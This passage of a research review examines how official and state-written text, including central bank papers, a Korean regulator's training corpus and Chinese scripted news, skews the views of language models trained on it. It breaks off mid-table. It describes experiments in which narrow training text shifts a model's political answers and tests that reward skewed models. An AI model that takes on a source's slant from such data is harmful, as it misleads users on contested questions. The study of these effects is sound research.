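For *Words That Unite The World* (2025), Shah, Sukhani and colleagues collected 380,200 sentences from 25 central banks, mostly from minutes of policy meetings, and labelled 1,000 from each bank as hawkish, dovish, neutral or irrelevant. "Stance" here again means a position on interest rates, not on the central bank itself.

A model trained on all the banks labelled sentences better than models trained on one bank each, and the gain was larger for banks whose language resembled the others'. The pooled model also did well on text from the Czech National Bank, which was not in its training data. Part of the gain may come from having 25 times as many examples, but the larger gain for banks with similar language suggests that central banks share a good deal of phrasing. Minutes from 25 banks are therefore probably less varied than one would expect from 25 sources. However, banks that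 share phrasing may still hold different opinions, since a hawk and a dove can use the same vocabulary.

Shah and colleagues also showed how a lean in labels could reach written text. They had GPT-4.1 draft minutes for recent meetings and used their own classifier to measure how hawkish the drafts were. They suggest using such classifiers to evaluate generated policy text. If a developer trained a new model only on drafts that a classifier scored well, any lean in the classifier would pass into the new model's answers. No one has tested this with central bank text.

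### The agreed statement and the transcript

What a committee publishes can differ sharply from what its members say in meetings. The FOMC issues a short statement after each meeting and releases a verbatim transcript five years later. *OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) cites earlier research that found members nearly always voted with the consensus, even when the transcripts showed notable disagreement.

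One sentence in their dataset reads, "Well, I'm clearly not in tune with the other members of the FOMC." The annotators read it in context and took it as support for tighter policy. The published statement includes such disagreement only in a line naming any member who voted against the decision. Gambacorta and colleagues took the Fed sentences for testing their models from these statements, which are the most carefully agreed text the committee produces.

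Kanganis and Keith used transcripts of 286 meetings between 1977 and 2008. They removed very short remarks and very long ones, which were nearly always staff briefings, and were left with 280,975 sentences. In a random sample of 200 sentences, 24.5 percent expressed an opinion, 13.5 percent expressed an opinion about monetary policy, and 7.5 percent took a side for or against tightening. If the 7.5 percent figure holds for the whole collection, about 21,000 sentences take a side, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 15 sentences.

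Because opinions were rare, the researchers used a model to find sentences likely to contain one, which three economics students then labeled. The dataset has 1,044 sentences, of which about half contain an opinion and 13.5 percent take a side. These sentences were selected for opinions, so the random sample is a better basis for judging how argumentative the meetings were.

Even transcripts are mostly not argument, and the argument they do contain is easy to lose in processing. In the random sample, 65 percent of the sentences the researchers judged for stance could be classified only with context from outside the sentence. "That sounds like a good idea" counted as opposition to tightening only because of what came before it. A builder who splits transcripts into separate sentences would therefore lose much of the disagreement.

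Software was not much help in finding dissent either. The best of the four models that Kanganis and Keith tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, classified stance correctly 61 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common label would have been correct 59 percent of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the final labels 79 to 89 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the accuracy of a dissent count from that period depends on the model used to produce it.

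Including transcripts in a training corpus would add committee members' disagreements about when and how far to move interest rates, but presumably much less debate about whether the institution should have the powers it has. Transcripts are also released after a five-year delay, so a corpus covering current policy could include the committee's agreed version but not the argument behind it.

### South Korea's corpus for financial firms

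South Korea's Financial Services Commission supplied text to firms that wanted to train their own models, rather than training one itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chair Kim So-Young Chairs 'Financial Sector AI Council' Meeting* reports the commission's concern that the main open models had been trained mostly on English and general text and had too little information about Korean finance. The commission planned to work with industry associations and research institutes, and to move quickly by starting with material that was already public, such as financial regulations.

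The corpus became available on March 31, 2025, and was free during a pilot that ran to the end of June. It had 12,600 items and took up about 45 gigabytes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Specialized Korean Corpus*.

| Use | Items | Share | Reported content |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pretraining | 6,700 | 53% | Dictionaries of financial terms and general financial knowledge |
| Additional training | 1,100 | 9% | Explanations of policy, regulations and guidelines, basic training materials |
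| Retrieval | 3,800 | 30% | Documents a model can consult while answering |
| Evaluation | 1,000 | 8% | Tests of knowledge, reasoning and potential harmfulness |

The items average about 3.6 megabytes, so many must be whole documents or larger files. The total is not comparable with JaFIn's 1,490 short questions and answers.

Only some of the sources are official. The pretraining part draws on the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, and the Korea Federation of Banks, which represents banks. The additional training part includes material from the Korea Insurance Training Institute. Industry bodies could add a second viewpoint, because banks and their regulators disagree about issues such as how much capital banks should hold. But dictionaries and training manuals are unlikely to cover those disagreements. The reported sources also include no consumer groups, which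 often criticize both banks and regulators.

The 1,100 items for additional training, which include explanations of government policy, are probably the part most likely to carry the commission's framing. They are also the smallest of the three parts used in a model. The 3,800 retrieval items are less concerning because a bank can easily add to them.

Korean firms also collect their own text. According to The Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Introduces First Financial Specialized Private LLM in Internet Banking*, K Bank, an internet bank, trained a private model on publications from public financial institutions and academic societies. The bank compared the amount of text to 100 million books. Academic societies are more likely than banking associations to publish criticism of financial policy, so this mix may be broader than the commission's. The bank evaluated the model with material from 23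 certification exams. Like the Japanese exam benchmarks, this material cannot be used to determine whether the criticism affected the model.

### When one authority supplies both the training data and the test

The commission built the evaluation items separately from the training data, so a model cannot score well just by memorising the answers. The Asia Business Daily reports that firms can use the items to verify a model's objective performance and fairness. However, the training text and the answer key could still frame issues in the same way.

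A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that answers to a contested question can be placed on a scale from critical to favorable, with a balanced answer at *t*. The training text moves the model's answer by an amount *b*<sub>train</sub>, and the same authority's outlook moves the answer key by *b*<sub>test</sub>. The error that the test measures is

$$|(t + b_{\text{train}}) - (t + b_{\text{test}})| = |b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{test}}|$$

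If the two shifts are equal, the measured error is zero, however large the shifts are. A balanced model, with a *b*<sub>train</sub> of zero, would have a measured error as large as the shift in the key, so the test would rank the skewed model above it.

On a factual question, both shifts are zero and the arrangement does no harm. A regulator is well placed to write questions about its own disclosure rules, and a shared test lets small firms compare models they could not evaluate alone. Much of the Korean test may well be of this kind. The arrangement is a problem only for contested questions, such as whether limits on household borrowing do more good than harm. The reported description doesn't suggest that the test covers such questions, and if it doesn't, a high score is not evidence about skew.

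The BIS was in a similar position with its list of idioms, since it chose both the training corpus and the correct answers. Its other tests had some outside input, as the labels for the Fed statements came from an earlier study by academic economists and the team checked the labels for the news summaries against market prices. Retraining raised accuracy by at least 30 percentage points on the idioms but only about three on the Fed statements, and the retrained models did much worse than general ones on the news. The tasks differ in too many other ways for these results to prove that a developer's own test overstates a model's ability, but they are a good reason to use at least one test written by someone else.

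### Korea's newer rules and what they mean by bias

The commission planned to enlarge the corpus in the second half of 2025 and to support separate corpora for different parts of the industry from 2026. On December 22, 2025, it opened a Financial Sector AI Platform, which Korea Credit Information Services operates. The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Chairman Kwon Daeyoung of the FSC* reports that the platform offers models, applications and data that AI experts selected as suitable for finance, along with an environment for testing services. The article does not mention a larger corpus, so it is unclear whether the expansion took place.

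South Korea's revised guidelines for AI in finance took effect on June 22, 2026. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026) lists seven principles, which firms apply at their own discretion unless the national AI law already binds them. One is that the data and models behind an AI agent should be credible. Official text almost automatically counts as credible, even where it leaves out critics. Another principle is that consumers' interests come first. A firm could reasonably conclude that customers should hear the case against a product or policy, but the commission's summary does not state this.

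In August 2026 the Financial Security Institute, which works with financial firms on security, announced a framework for evaluating those firms' AI systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026) lists its ten items. Six concern safety, including detecting attacks and checking models from outside suppliers. The other four, on reliability, are performance, data quality, explainability, and "fairness and bias." For fairness and bias, assessors will look at how a firm manages bias while a model is in use.

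"Bias" in the new framework probably means unequal treatment of groups of customers. The newspaper's report does not define the word, but the institute drew on the commission's guidelines when it wrote the framework, and the commission's 2021 guidelines point to discrimination. They called for fairness standards to prevent violations of rights "such as discrimination against certain groups," according to the law firm Lee & Ko. They were also meant to prevent unreasonable discrimination against consumers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Unveils 'AI Guidelines in Finance'*. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, lists "fairness and bias checks" together among the June guidelines' expectations for firms.

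Assessors commonly measure that kind of bias by comparing outcomes between groups. For a model that approves loans, one such measure is

$$\Delta = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group B})$$

A value far from zero needs an explanation. The same comparison would not detect viewpoint skew. If a chatbot gives every customer the regulator's case for a borrowing limit and never mentions the objections, men and women get the same one-sided answer, as do people from Seoul and Busan, so the difference between groups is zero.

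A financial regulator has good reason to look for discrimination first, since an unfair refusal can leave someone without a home and a one-sided explanation rarely does. The item on data quality could still cover viewpoint, because assessors will check whether data are accurate, complete and consistent. Data engineers normally call a dataset complete when no records or fields are missing, but an assessor could also ask whether a corpus that explains a policy includes the views of anyone who opposes it. The institute planned to refine its criteria in trials with financial firms in the second half of 2026, before full evaluations begin in 2027.

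## How central bank research on quantitative easing differs from academic research

Researchers can check whether official text favors one viewpoint by comparing it with what outsiders write on the same question, which doesn't require training a model. The best-studied example is quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds, mostly government debt, with newly created money. The purchases raise bond prices and so lower long-term interest rates, which is useful when the bank has little room left to cut its short-term rate.

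Much of the research on whether QE worked comes from the central banks that carried it out. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compare this research with that of academics, and liken a central bank evaluating QE to a drug company testing its own drug. The comparison is directly relevant to language models trained mostly on central bank research papers, such as those of the BIS.

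### How the comparison worked

In the summer of 2019 the team searched Google Scholar and the economics index RePEc IDEAS for 40 phrases, such as "large-scale asset purchases." Two economists independently read the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results. They kept papers with original estimates of how the policy affected output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area. They then checked every paper that these papers cited or that cited them, and did the same for the new papers they found. They left out literature reviews, student theses, papers not in English and anything released after June 2018. This gave them 54 papers by 116 authors. About a fifth of the papers study related programs, such as long-term loans to banks.

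The team classed authors by their main employer when the paper first came out. Each BIS employee counted as half a central banker, and everyone else outside central banks counted as an academic, including staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and private firms. Each paper's score was the share of its authors who were central bankers. Only 13 of the 54 papers scored zero.

For each paper, the team recorded the result that its authors presented as their main one, expressed as

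$$\text{effect} = \frac{Y - \hat{Y}}{\hat{Y}}$$

where *Y* is the level of output or prices with the policy and *Ŷ* the level the paper estimates without it. The peak effect is the largest value this gap reaches. The team also recorded its value at the end of the period each paper covers. Nobody can observe *Ŷ*, so every estimate depends on a model of an economy that never existed, which leaves researchers a good deal of room for judgment.

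### What the two groups reported

| Average across papers | At least one central bank author | All papers | No central bank author |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.57% | 1.00% |
| Effect on output at end of period | 1.06% | 0.87% | 0.48% |
| Peak effect on price level | 1.79% | 1.42% | 0.54% |
| Effect on price level at end of period | 1.35% | 0.89% | −0.21% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 88% | 50% |

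Central bankers and academics both found on average that QE raised output, so they disagree mainly about how much. For purchases worth 1 percent of GDP, the average peak effect on output was 0.28 percent in central bankers' papers and 0.11 percent in academic papers. Because both figures are for purchases of the same size, the gap isn't simply a result of central bankers studying larger programs.

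To allow for other differences between papers, Fabo and colleagues fitted the equation

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta\,c_i + \gamma' X_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the effect that paper *i* found in country *j*, α the country's own average, *c* the share of central bank authors, and *X* the number of authors and their experience. β is the expected difference in *y* between a paper written entirely by central bankers and one written entirely by academics. The estimate is 0.72 percentage points for the peak effect on output, significant only at the 10 percent level, and 1.28 points for the peak effect on prices, significant at the usual 5 percent level.

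Suppose a reader wants to know how much QE raised output at its peak. Someone who has only the central bank papers would average them and answer 1.75 percent. Someone with all the papers would answer 1.57 percent, so the first reader's figure is about 11 percent higher. The difference is this small because central bank papers also dominate the full set. If *w* is their share,

$$1.75\,w + 1.00\,(1 - w) = 1.57$$

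gives a *w* of about 0.76. If both groups had equal weight, the answer would fall to about 1.38 percent. A model builder who adds the rest of the literature to a central bank corpus would therefore correct less of the lean than they might expect.

### Wording

Fabo and colleagues also compared the tone of the abstracts, using a list of adjectives that present QE as powerful, such as "sizable" and "effective," and adjectives that present it as weak, such as "negligible." Each abstract's score was its share of positive adjectives minus its share of negative ones. Papers written entirely by central bankers scored 0.056 higher, or about one more favorable adjective in every 18. Few readers would notice this in a single abstract, but it could add up over thousands. Central bankers also tended to use more favorable words for effects of the same size, though this result was weaker.

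The finding depends on Fabo and colleagues' own word list, because two standard lists showed no significant difference. The team has good reasons to distrust the standard lists. One list, built for company filings, counts "argue" as negative and does not count "significant" as positive.

### Careers and management

One possible explanation is that favorable findings help a central banker's career. The team ranked job titles on a six-point scale and followed 27 central bank authors to their next career change. Authors whose estimates of the peak effect on output were one standard deviation larger rose about 0.6 of a rank more, a little over half the step from economist to senior economist.

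This evidence is weak. The calculation estimates about a dozen coefficients from 31 observations, and the link is no longer significant when the sample includes authors with no recorded career change. Estimates of the effect on inflation had no significant link with careers. Staff loyal to the bank may also work harder and earn promotion that way.

The team's survey of central banks gives more direct evidence of management's role. Of the 54 heads of research they invited, 24 replied. At 17 of these banks, managers at least sometimes assign research topics. At 21, managers at least sometimes review drafts before release, including nine where they review every draft. At eight, the board at least sometimes approves papers.

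At 18 banks, "not robust or not significant" results are at least sometimes grounds for withholding a paper. The rule may well be meant to ensure quality, but it would also hold back papers that found QE had no clear effect, which could help explain why no central bank paper in the sample reported an insignificant effect on output. But academic journals also filter out weak results, and many research managers simply help their staff write better papers. The banks that replied to the survey also overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the QE papers.

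If researchers tend to agree with their managers, a central bank whose leaders opposed QE should publish smaller estimates of its effects. The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank opposed QE, and papers by its staff put the peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academic average. Papers from other euro-area central banks put it 0.44 points above that average. Only two Bundesbank papers estimated this effect, so the evidence is weak, but the skew of a corpus may depend on which banks' papers it contains.

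### The dispute over outlying estimates

Fabo and colleagues fitted their equation using ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. Extreme papers have a lot of influence because a paper four points from the fitted line adds 16 times as much to that sum as a paper one point away. Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few very large estimates could be distorting the results. They disclose that the sample includes a study they published while at the Bank of England, and it is one of the papers with the largest effects.

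They repeated the analysis with median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors:

$$\text{least squares: } \min \sum_i e_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{median regression: } \min \sum_i |e_i|$$

With this method, a paper four points away counts only four times as much as a paper one point away. The estimated gaps shrank by half on average, and only 2 of 24 were significant at the 5 percent level. With a method that can disregard extreme papers altogether, none of the gaps were significant. Deleting the most extreme estimates and keeping least squares weakened the results less, with 11 of the 12 results for inflation staying significant at the 5 percent level, but only 3 of the 12 for output.

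Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, replied that the large estimates are credible and deserve full weight, just as a seismologist would not play down major earthquakes. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output all appeared in respectable journals, including the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, and averaged well over 200 citations. But two of them, with 741 and 316 citations, account for most of that average. The other three had 40, 31 and 15, and the one with 15 reported the largest effect. They also state that none of the ten papers with the largest peak effects on output was written solely by academics, although a purely academic paper ranks ninth in the data the team published in 2021.

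The team then estimated the gap separately for papers with small, middling and large effects. Central bank estimates were higher at 151 of the 152 points they checked, but most of the differences were not significant. All 152 calculations use the same few dozen papers, so the results are far from independent. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published Weale and Wieladek's critique and the reply in 2024.

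A paper's influence is a weak reason to give its estimate full weight here, because a high citation count does not make the next central bank paper more likely to find a large effect too. Central bank papers still reported larger effects than academic ones when compared by median, which extreme papers barely affect. The median effect on output was 1.53 percent in central bank papers and 1.00 percent in academic ones, and the median effect on prices was 1.17 percent against 0.40 percent. The size of the gap, and whether it could be due to chance, depend on how much weight a handful of papers receive.

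The difference in tone held up under every method Weale and Wieladek tried. In a short version of their critique (2023), they also call the career result robust. That overstates their evidence, because they never retested the result with methods that resist outliers. When they recalculated the uncertainty using their own method, only one of the 12 career estimates was significant at the 5 percent level, compared with six in the original paper.

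### Which group is right

A gap between central bank and academic findings does not show which are closer to the truth. Central banks know their own programs better than outsiders do, employ many experts on the subject and have a reputation to protect. If QE had large effects, the academic papers are skewed.

The gap doesn't seem to arise because central banks do better research. The two groups published in journals of similar standing, and the gap was about as large when the team counted only published papers. Central bankers more often used models that derive the economy's behavior from assumptions about households and firms, while academics more often used statistical models of past data. The gap remained after the team accounted for this difference.

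The gap could also arise without any pressure from managers if economists who believe in policy intervention go to work for central banks and skeptics stay at universities. Fabo and colleagues have no evidence for or against this explanation.

Central bank research does not lean this way on every subject. In *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues analyzed 409 studies of ordinary interest-rate changes and found that central bank authors reported about the same average effects as other authors. Perhaps central banks had more to defend with QE because it was new and disputed, but this is a guess.

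Enzinger and colleagues also found that the literature as a whole reports too few weak or surprising results. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effects of interest-rate changes by half or more. If research on QE has the same problem, the academic average is not a neutral standard, and averaging central bank and academic estimates would not give the true effect either.

### From the papers to a trained model

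No one has published an experiment comparing the answers of a model trained on central bank papers about QE with those of a model trained on academic papers, so any effect on a model is an inference. The reader in the example averaged estimates, whereas a language model learns from wording and repetition, and central banks often repeat the favorable findings.

Fabo and colleagues give examples from speeches. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, cited a Fed study's estimate that bond purchases may have raised output by almost 3 percent, and spoke of "significant help for the economy." Two members of the European Central Bank's executive board cited an unpublished working paper from the bank that had found one of the largest effects on inflation. A corpus that combines speeches with research papers could contain the same favorable estimate many times. Some officials are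 more cautious, such as Andy Haldane of the Bank of England, who described the evidence in a lecture as "a bit mixed and a bit murky."

Later papers may repeat the verdict as background. *Are the effects of QE and tightening state contingent*, a 2026 paper on the Bank of England's website, calls it the "general consensus" that QE is an effective tool, citing three studies from the 54-paper sample, all written entirely or mostly by central bankers. It adds in the same passage that the effects probably depend on economic conditions. A model trained on many such introductions might learn to present QE's effectiveness as settled, even though each introduction describes its sources accurately.

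Central banks also publish evidence against their own research. The European Central Bank released Fabo and colleagues' 2021 paper in its own working paper series, and three of the four authors have posts at central banks. A corpus of central bank research could therefore include this paper, which offers one of the best reasons to read that research with care.

### When official bodies publish criticism of themselves

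Some official evaluations are much harsher. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund had given so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. One cause it named was groupthink, the tendency of people in a close group to share assumptions without challenging them. IMF staff had generally thought a major crisis in rich countries unlikely, and they had little incentive to argue otherwise.

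Fabo and colleagues quote two more evaluations. A 2016 independent review of BIS research noted that it tended to be "slanted to support the 'house view'," especially on monetary policy. A 2006 evaluation of World Bank research found that the bank gave great prominence to internal research that favored its positions and ignored unfavorable research.

Evaluators like these often have access to staff and internal documents that outside critics lack. But a training set of everything the IMF published would contain far more routine reports from before the crisis than evaluations of them. The evaluation came out more than two years after the crisis began and deals mainly with how the IMF operated. A model could learn from it that the Fund suffered from groupthink without becoming more accurate about whether a particular policy succeeded.

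## What training on state-written news did to a model's answers

No one has tested a model trained on QE papers, so evidence on how one-sided text affects a model's answers has to come from other subjects. The closest controlled test concerns Chinese politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* article, Waight, Yang and colleagues trained copies of one model on different kinds of Chinese text and asked each copy the same political questions. Training on text written for the state made the answers more favorable to the state, and the effect was stronger than with other Chinese text.

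### Three matched sets of Chinese text

China's central government sometimes gives newspapers a script and directs them to print it. Waight and colleagues collected about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, and estimated that 5.6 percent followed such a script. They built two sets of 41,517 articles each from this collection. The first contained scripted news, and the second contained articles that the newspapers had written themselves, though still under state control. Each article in the second set matched a scripted one in broad topic, year and length. A third set contained ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, a public collection of training text, excluding pages that shared much wording with state texts.

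The researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text and so probably on almost no Chinese state news. They used LoRA to continue the pretraining of a separate copy on each set. Each copy trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave every saved version and the base model the same short round of instruction tuning, mostly in English, so that each could answer questions.

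The researchers tested the models with 144 Chinese-language prompts about China. Just under a third were about leaders such as Mao Zedong and Xi Jinping, and the rest were about the country, its political system and its institutions. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared a retrained model's answer with the base model's and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. The score *W* is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o chose the retrained model's answer, so 0.5 means no difference from the base model.

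With scripted news alone, a high score would have had several possible explanations. Any Chinese text might make the model warmer toward China, or any Chinese newspaper coverage might. The other two sets allow a rough separation:

$$W_{\text{scripted}} - 0.5 = \underbrace{(W_{\text{web}} - 0.5)}_{\text{Chinese text}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{news}} - W_{\text{web}})}_{\text{state-controlled news}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{scripted}} - W_{\text{news}})}_{\text{scripting}}$$

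The last term compares articles in the same language, from the same years and on broadly the same subjects, so it comes closest to measuring the effect of the state's own writing. The match is imperfect because the topics were as broad as "business and finance", and the scripted articles may have covered different events from the comparison articles. The comparison articles also came from a controlled press, so the term probably understates the difference between state-written news and news from a free press.

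### What changed in the answers

After 6,400 examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favorable answer on about 115 of the 144 prompts, or almost 80 percent. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the number Hirano and Imajo used to build their Japanese financial model. Training on the other state-controlled news or on the general web text also raised that share, but by less.

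General Chinese web text may have shifted the model's answers because Chinese web pages are more favorable to China than the English pages that made up most of Llama 2's training data. Censorship also removes criticism from Chinese websites, and the team's filter could catch only pages that repeated the state's wording. Whatever the reason, a researcher who had compared the scripted-news model only with its base model would have attributed some of the effect of Chinese text in general to the scripts. Tests of financial models could have the same problem. A model trained on Bank of Japan speeches might give more favorable answers about the bank than its base model does because Japanese financial writing in general tends to favor the bank. To check this, researchers would need a second model trained on Japanese financial text from outside the bank, matched on subject and date.

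The score gives the direction of a change but not its size, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a complete reversal. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in favorable answers.

The answers to two of the questions, translated and shortened here, give a better sense of the size.

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
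|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | Yes, to a certain extent |
| Trained on general web text | Yes, a unitary state led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system with free voting |
| Trained on other state-controlled news | No, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system | Yes, but the government may influence results and must approve candidates |
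| Trained on scripted news | No, a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, with strict oversight and severe punishment for misconduct |

On the first question, training on either kind of newspaper text reversed the base model's answer, but only the scripted news led the model to call China a democracy. The model presented "people's democracy", the Chinese government's description of its system, as fact.

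The answers to the second question fall in a different order. The model trained on ordinary state-controlled news gave the most critical of the four answers, more critical than the base model's. The model trained on web text made a factual error about multi-party elections. Single answers from a model of this size vary a lot, so the result is based on all 144 prompts together.

Seven of the 144 prompts were about China's central bank, including questions about whether it is corrupt, whether it is trustworthy and whether it can serve the people's interests. Waight and colleagues report no separate results for these prompts, and seven would be too few to show much. The overall result therefore includes answers about a financial authority, but it doesn't show that those answers changed.

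The effect was largely confined to answers about China, the subject of the training text. Answers about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States changed much less. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also made answers about China more favorable in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share some written characters with simplified Chinese, and therefore some tokens.

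### How closely the experiment resembles financial training

One of the journal's referees objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training because companies use huge, mixed collections in which government propaganda is a small part, while this experiment trained a small model on almost nothing else. The referee found it unsurprising that the model's answers then matched the views in its training text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They trained their model on the state's text last, and text used late in training probably influences a model more than earlier text. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

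The objection is weaker for specialised financial models. A university group or central bank that continues the pretraining of a general model on central bank documents also uses a narrow collection and adds it at the end. The experiment therefore resembles their method fairly well, even though it differs greatly from how OpenAI trains a model.

The main experiment used LoRA with a *k* of 32. The results were much the same with a *k* of 8, the value Tanabe and colleagues chose for JaFIn, and with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. But the effect of all three sets shrank when the researchers translated the instruction tuning examples into Chinese. Later tuning in the same language can apparently undo part of what continued pretraining did, so researchers should test a financial model in its finished form.

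The Chinese experiment used continued pretraining, but JaFIn is an instruction tuning set, so experiments with small instruction sets are better evidence on whether JaFIn could change a model's views. The Chinese experiment is closer to Hirano and Imajo's continued pretraining on Bank of Japan speeches and minutes, although their model already knew Japanese well and their collection was more varied.

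The texts also had different purposes. A scripted article is meant to persuade, and it appears under a newspaper's name in a country that suppresses replies. A ministry's FAQ page explains a term under the ministry's own name, and anyone in Japan is free to publish criticism of it. A Japanese base model was probably trained on some of that criticism before its financial training, whereas Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text. Both differences suggest that official financial text would have a weaker effect, though no experiment has measured how much weaker.

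Most of the explanations in JaFIn do not name their author, so a model trained on them gets little more indication of the source than it would from a scripted article.

### Signs of state text in commercial models

The other five studies look for the same influence in models whose training nobody outside the companies can control. The researchers first searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for state wording. They compared five-word sequences using cosine similarity,

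$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where *a* and *b* list how often each sequence occurs in two documents. The measure is 0 when the documents share no sequence and 1 when they use the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. In a check of pairs just above that threshold, one human reader judged 86 percent to involve copying and another 95 percent.

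About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched either scripted news or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the search term.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a builder who blocked government websites would miss most of these documents. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that the problem includes "recirculation," in which state phrasing spreads through reposts and ordinary web pages. Financial definitions can spread similarly, as the Cabinet Office note on the primary balance and the nearly identical JaFIn entry illustrate. The same search could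 measure how much of the financial web repeats a ministry's phrasing, but it would need a further step to separate definitions, which people have good reason to copy, from judgments.

Next, the team gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Web pages that began with the same ten words continued in more varied ways, so the state phrases were not easier to guess. The models had most likely seen the phrases in training.

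If state text in one language influences a model, the model's answers in that language should be the most favorable to that state. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese to be more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave a similar result. Language differences alone aren't enough to establish the cause, since Chinese speakers outside state media may also write more favorably about China, so the argument relies heavily on the training experiment.

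The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models gave more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language. Japan was in the middle of the five press-freedom categories, "Problematic," along with 15 other countries including Poland, Greece and Brazil. The overall pattern therefore gives no reason to expect a strong pro-government lean in ordinary models' Japanese answers. The study is also weak evidence about financial policy, because its questions were about leaders, political institutions and systems of government, and the central bank was only one of the items covered.

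The commercial models in the article date from 2024 or earlier. The team has since repeated three of the studies on newer models, but did not repeat the training experiment on any model newer than Llama 3.1. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and again finds more favorable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The audit leaves out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so the models' results are not all based on the same questions.

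### When an institution can influence a model

Waight and colleagues expect the same thing to happen with other institutions, most strongly when an institution produces a large amount of a particular kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country.

Japan's finance ministry and central bank meet some of these conditions. Japanese is one of the 37 languages in the cross-country study, and models are trained on far less of it than of English. Official definitions are highly consistent, but official judgments are less so, since the prime minister has criticised the primary balance target that the finance ministry defended. Newspapers, brokers and economists write a great deal about Japanese monetary policy, so official text probably doesn't dominate that subject on the web. It may well dominate narrower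 ones, such as the management of state property.

The US Federal Reserve and the SEC write in English, and a model's English training data also includes critics from all over the world. General models should therefore be more exposed to official framing in Japanese than in English. This is an inference from the conditions, which are themselves a hypothesis.

In financial training, the builder decides how much official text the model sees. Public bodies supplied most of JaFIn, regardless of their share of the Japanese web. Even an institution with many critics can therefore have the volume of text needed to influence a model's answers, if the training set leaves those critics out.

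The team tested the idea on childhood vaccine schedules, a subject much closer to a ministry's FAQ than to propaganda. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on the age at which children should receive particular doses. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, for the recommended ages. The models most often gave the US recommendation, whatever the language.

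For the 487 recommendations that differed from the American one, the local answer was more likely when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. The estimated chance that GPT-4o gave the local recommendation was 8 percent for a country with 60 percent of its language's speakers and 16.8 percent for a country with 98 percent. Sometimes a model also named the country's health ministry as its source without being asked.

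This is the best evidence in the article that ordinary official information can influence a model, but the influence was weak. Even in the most favorable case, GPT-4o failed to give the local recommendation more than 80 percent of the time. The main problem was that the local authority had too little influence, and a parent who followed the answer could have had a child vaccinated at the wrong age for their country. Giving a Japanese taxpayer an American rule is the same kind of mistake, and such mistakes are a good argument for training on official text. The vaccine questions had correct answers, so they cannot show whether official text spreads an institution's judgments as well as its rules.

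### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the search for state text beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for training models. They used an existing database to label each outlet as editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT.

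Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages, so the share of English pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
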